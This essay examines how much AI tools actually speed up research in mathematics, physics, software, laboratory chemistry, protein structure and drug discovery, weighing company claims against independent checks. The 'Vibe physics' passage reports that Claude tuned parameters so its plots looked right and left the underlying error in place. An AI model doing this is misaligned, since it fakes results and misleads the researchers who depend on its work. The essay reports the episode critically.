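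In mathematics, the slowest step is now human understanding, at least for results written in Lean. This holds back further discoveries by people more than those by AI systems. An AI system can use a theorem in its next proof as soon as Lean accepts it, whereas a person who wants to adapt the method has to know why it works. In *AI being great at math makes human mathematicians more valuable, not less*, Campante expects good explanations to become more valuable as proofs become easier to produce. But Tao told Bumiller, in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'*, that young mathematicians may lose years of work when a company publishes the answer first.

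### Calculations in theoretical physics

Theoretical physicists also work mostly by reasoning, but they can't use a Lean library to check whether a theory describes the world. They can check whether a result follows from its assumptions, but somebody still has to judge the assumptions.

One AI-assisted result that could be assessed with little judgment was a calculation about gluons, the particles that hold quarks together. Physicists describe a collision by an amplitude, a number whose squared size gives the probability of an outcome. According to textbooks, the simplest approximation to the amplitude is zero when all the gluons but one spin the same way relative to their motion. In February 2026 a team of physicists, one of them employed by OpenAI, published an exception for gluons whose momenta line up in a special way. The team had worked out very long expressions by hand for cases with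 up to six gluons. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro simplified them, found a pattern and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. Another OpenAI system then proved the formula in about 12 hours, and the physicists checked the proof in about a week.

The physicists chose the question and supplied the worked examples, so the machine's contribution resembles BACON's, although the formula was new. The team spent a week checking the proof, and would have needed that week even if the proof had taken 12 minutes instead of 12 hours.

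In *Vibe physics*, a 2026 article for Anthropic, the Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz describes supervising Claude on a calculation about the debris of particle collisions. Claude had a first draft within days, but it had adjusted some parameters to make its plots look right instead of finding the mistake. Schwartz had to do much of the checking himself, and he could find the errors only because he was an expert on the subject. The paper went through more than 100 drafts in about two weeks. By his own estimate, the work would otherwise have taken about a year, roughly 25 times as long.

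### A theory of quantum gravity

Physicists have not fully combined general relativity with quantum mechanics. When they treat gravity as small ripples and calculate how these interact, they get infinite answers. On 25 November 2026 Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at OpenAI with a Stanford affiliation, posted a 54-page preprint in which he claims to get finite answers. He had worked with GPT-6 Astra for months and used about 400 million tokens, according to Exame's *Pesquisador da OpenAI usa GPT-6 Astra para propor teoria da gravidade quântica* (2026).

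Chandrasekaran studies the region that light from one event can reach and from which light can still reach a later event. He solves some of Einstein's equations on its boundary, then turns the remaining variables into quantum ones. From this he derives a finite amplitude for creating and destroying a pair of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. He also recovers Stephen Hawking and Jacob Bekenstein's rule that a black hole's entropy is a quarter of its surface area, in suitable units.

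Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, published a reply the next day, *Has AI come for quantum gravity?* (2026), which says that the preprint does not come close to establishing a quantum theory of gravity. The preprint starts from a classical theory and turns its variables into quantum ones, an approach that stalled in the 1980s. One difficulty is that the order of multiplication matters in quantum theory, so the classical product xp could become xp, px or an average of the two, and these choices can lead to different theories. The chosen theory is also not guaranteed to reproduce general relativity at large scales.

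ixbt.com's *ИИ решил проблему квантовой гравитации?* (2026) summarises a further objection. In general relativity the laws must not depend on the choice of coordinates. Chandrasekaran makes this an axiom of his theory but does not show that any consistent theory satisfies all his axioms. If none does, a finite answer means little.

Rzeczpospolita's *Naukowcy łamali sobie głowę niemal 100 lat. „Ostateczny Święty Graal fizyki” odnaleziony* reports other reactions to the preprint. Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia University, dismissed it as worthless and a publicity stunt. The physicist Nirmalya Kajuri pointed out that it contains calculations that would once have taken years. Both could be right, since the calculations could be correct but rest on wrong assumptions.

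Oppenheim defends his own rival theory, as Xataka's *Llevamos décadas tratando de unir la relatividad y la física cuántica* points out, but his objections do not depend on it. The preprint also describes only empty space, relies on one step that Chandrasekaran himself calls heuristic, and predicts nothing that anyone can measure yet. Even if other theorists found no mistakes in it, physicists would still have to wait for a test.

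The AI sped up the calculations in all three cases. Experts could finish checking the gluon result in a week because they agreed on what a correct answer would look like. They do not agree on this for quantum gravity, so faster calculation may mostly give them more proposals to read. AI could also help review them. Oppenheim had Claude review the preprint, and it listed more than ten problems, though someone has to decide which of them are real.

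### Code and finished programs

Software development differs from science, but researchers can count its output at each stage. In 2026 the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI tools had raised coding activity by as much as 180 per cent, while releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent and downloads did not rise to match.

Suppose programmers write code 2.8 times as fast and do everything else at the old speed. By the speed-up formula for research, releases would rise by 30 per cent if writing code had taken up about 36 per cent of the work. The rest would be deciding what to build, reviewing and testing it, and fixing what breaks. This estimate is rough because the 2.8 comes from a 180 per cent increase, which is the largest effect, not the average, and because more code can mean longer programs rather than more work done. Still, this is some of the best evidence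 that making one step much faster can speed up the whole process only slightly.

### Robots, proteins and enzymes

Laboratory robots can speed up experiments as well as planning. In 2020, a robot chemist at the University of Liverpool ran 688 experiments in eight days to look for a better catalyst, and found a mixture six times as active as the one it started from. More recently, OpenAI connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory run by the company Ginkgo Bioworks to reduce the cost of making proteins outside living cells. They tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40 per cent. The work still took six rounds because the model needed the results of each round to plan the next, so a faster model would have shortened only the planning between rounds.

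Robots can also produce results faster than people can interpret them correctly. In 2023, researchers at Berkeley reported that their automated laboratory, the A-Lab, had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. A group that included Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton re-examined the X-ray data and concluded that the A-Lab had made no new materials. Many of the products were probably known compounds with their atoms mixed up instead of ordered, and the A-Lab's software had trouble telling disordered compounds from ordered ones. Automation had sped up mixing and heating the powders, but the team still needed careful chemists to identify the products.

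AlphaFold can spare biologists some of the experiments they used to need to find a protein's shape with X-rays. They grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it and record the pattern of spots that the scattered X-rays make on a detector. To calculate the shape, they need both the brightness of each spot and the phase of the wave, meaning where its peaks fall, but the detector records only the brightness. They often used to get the phases by preparing more crystals with heavy atoms in them. A shape predicted by AlphaFold can now provide approximate phases instead. Tom Terwilliger and colleagues tested an automatic version of this method on 215 recent structures. In 87 per cent of cases it placed at least half of the protein's backbone within 0.2 nanometres of its position in the published structure.

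Biologists still have to make the protein and get it to crystallise, which can take months or fail altogether. They also still need these experiments to check AlphaFold's predictions. In a later comparison, Terwilliger and colleagues found that about a tenth of the parts AlphaFold predicted with the highest confidence were clearly in the wrong place. Google DeepMind, which makes AlphaFold, cites an analysis in which AlphaFold users submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. If this is right, predictions have so far led to more experiments, not fewer, although the busiest laboratories may have been the first to adopt the tool.

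An AI's contribution is harder to identify when it joins a project late. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times then reported that a group in Copenhagen had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. As with Moderna's two-day vaccine design, the measured speed depends on the starting date. Most of those four years would count as evidence delay, and a claim about how quickly Claude reached its conclusion would leave them out.

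### Drugs and patients

Companies have used AI to find promising drugs much faster. Insilico Medicine says it took 18 months from choosing a target in the body to choosing rentosertib, a drug for a fatal scarring of the lungs. The programme began in 2019, and the company published the results of a trial in 2025. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than before, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. Each group had only 17 or 18 people, so the drug still needs larger and longer trials.

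Suppose a drug normally takes 12 years to develop, including four to find the molecule. Cutting those four years to one and a half would reduce the total to nine and a half, a compression factor of 1.3. An AI that chose drugs less likely to fail would save more time.

The evidence on whether AI makes new drugs less likely to fail in trials is mixed. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues looked at drugs that AI had helped to discover. Between 80 and 90 per cent passed the first stage of trials, which mainly tests safety, compared with roughly half of drugs in the past. About 40 per cent passed the second stage, which tests whether a drug works. That is close to the usual rate, though very few of the drugs had got that far. AI seems to have become better at designing molecules that behave well in the body than at predicting which targets a drug should act on to cure a disease.

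Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, has gone further and succeeded in large trials at the end of 2025. The companies that designed it relied heavily on simulating the physics of molecules, so not everyone would call it an AI drug. A patient's skin takes weeks to clear however the drug was designed. Experiments clearly determine the pace here, and people add little to the wait by checking the AI's work.

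### Self-reports, chosen successes and a paper that MIT disowned

Most of the figures about how these systems worked come from the companies that sell them. Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery* points out that Alpöge announced his proof the day after Anthropic's stock market debut. He acknowledged that people could view the timing cynically. The timing doesn't affect whether the theorem is true, because anyone with enough computing power can run the Lean checks. But those checks can't confirm that the work took six weeks or show how much Alpöge guided Claude, and they can't confirm OpenAI's figure of 88 hours either.

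Companies also choose which successes to announce. Early in 2026 Tao estimated that AI tools solved only one or two per cent of the open problems they tried from a list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Anyone who read only the announcements would have thought the success rate was far higher. The models have improved a great deal since then, but judging them fairly still requires counting their attempts as well as their successes.

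People can misjudge their own speed even when they have no financial interest in the answer. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly assigned tasks to 16 experienced programmers to do with or without AI tools. They took 19 per cent longer with the tools but believed afterwards that the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. Today's tools are much better, so the slowdown may well have disappeared, but the programmers' error is a reason to treat estimates like Schwartz's with caution.

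In May 2025 MIT asked for the withdrawal of a study that had seemed to provide much better evidence about laboratories, saying it had no confidence in the origin or validity of the data. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, had published the study in November 2024, and prominent economists had praised it. It covered 1,018 scientists at an unnamed American company, which had supposedly given them an AI tool for designing materials, with some teams chosen at random to get it earlier than others. The paper reported that scientists with the tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and filed 39 per cent more patents.

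Its figures are therefore worthless, but the design was good. A company with many laboratories could run the trial for real and count only the materials that another laboratory managed to make from the recipe.
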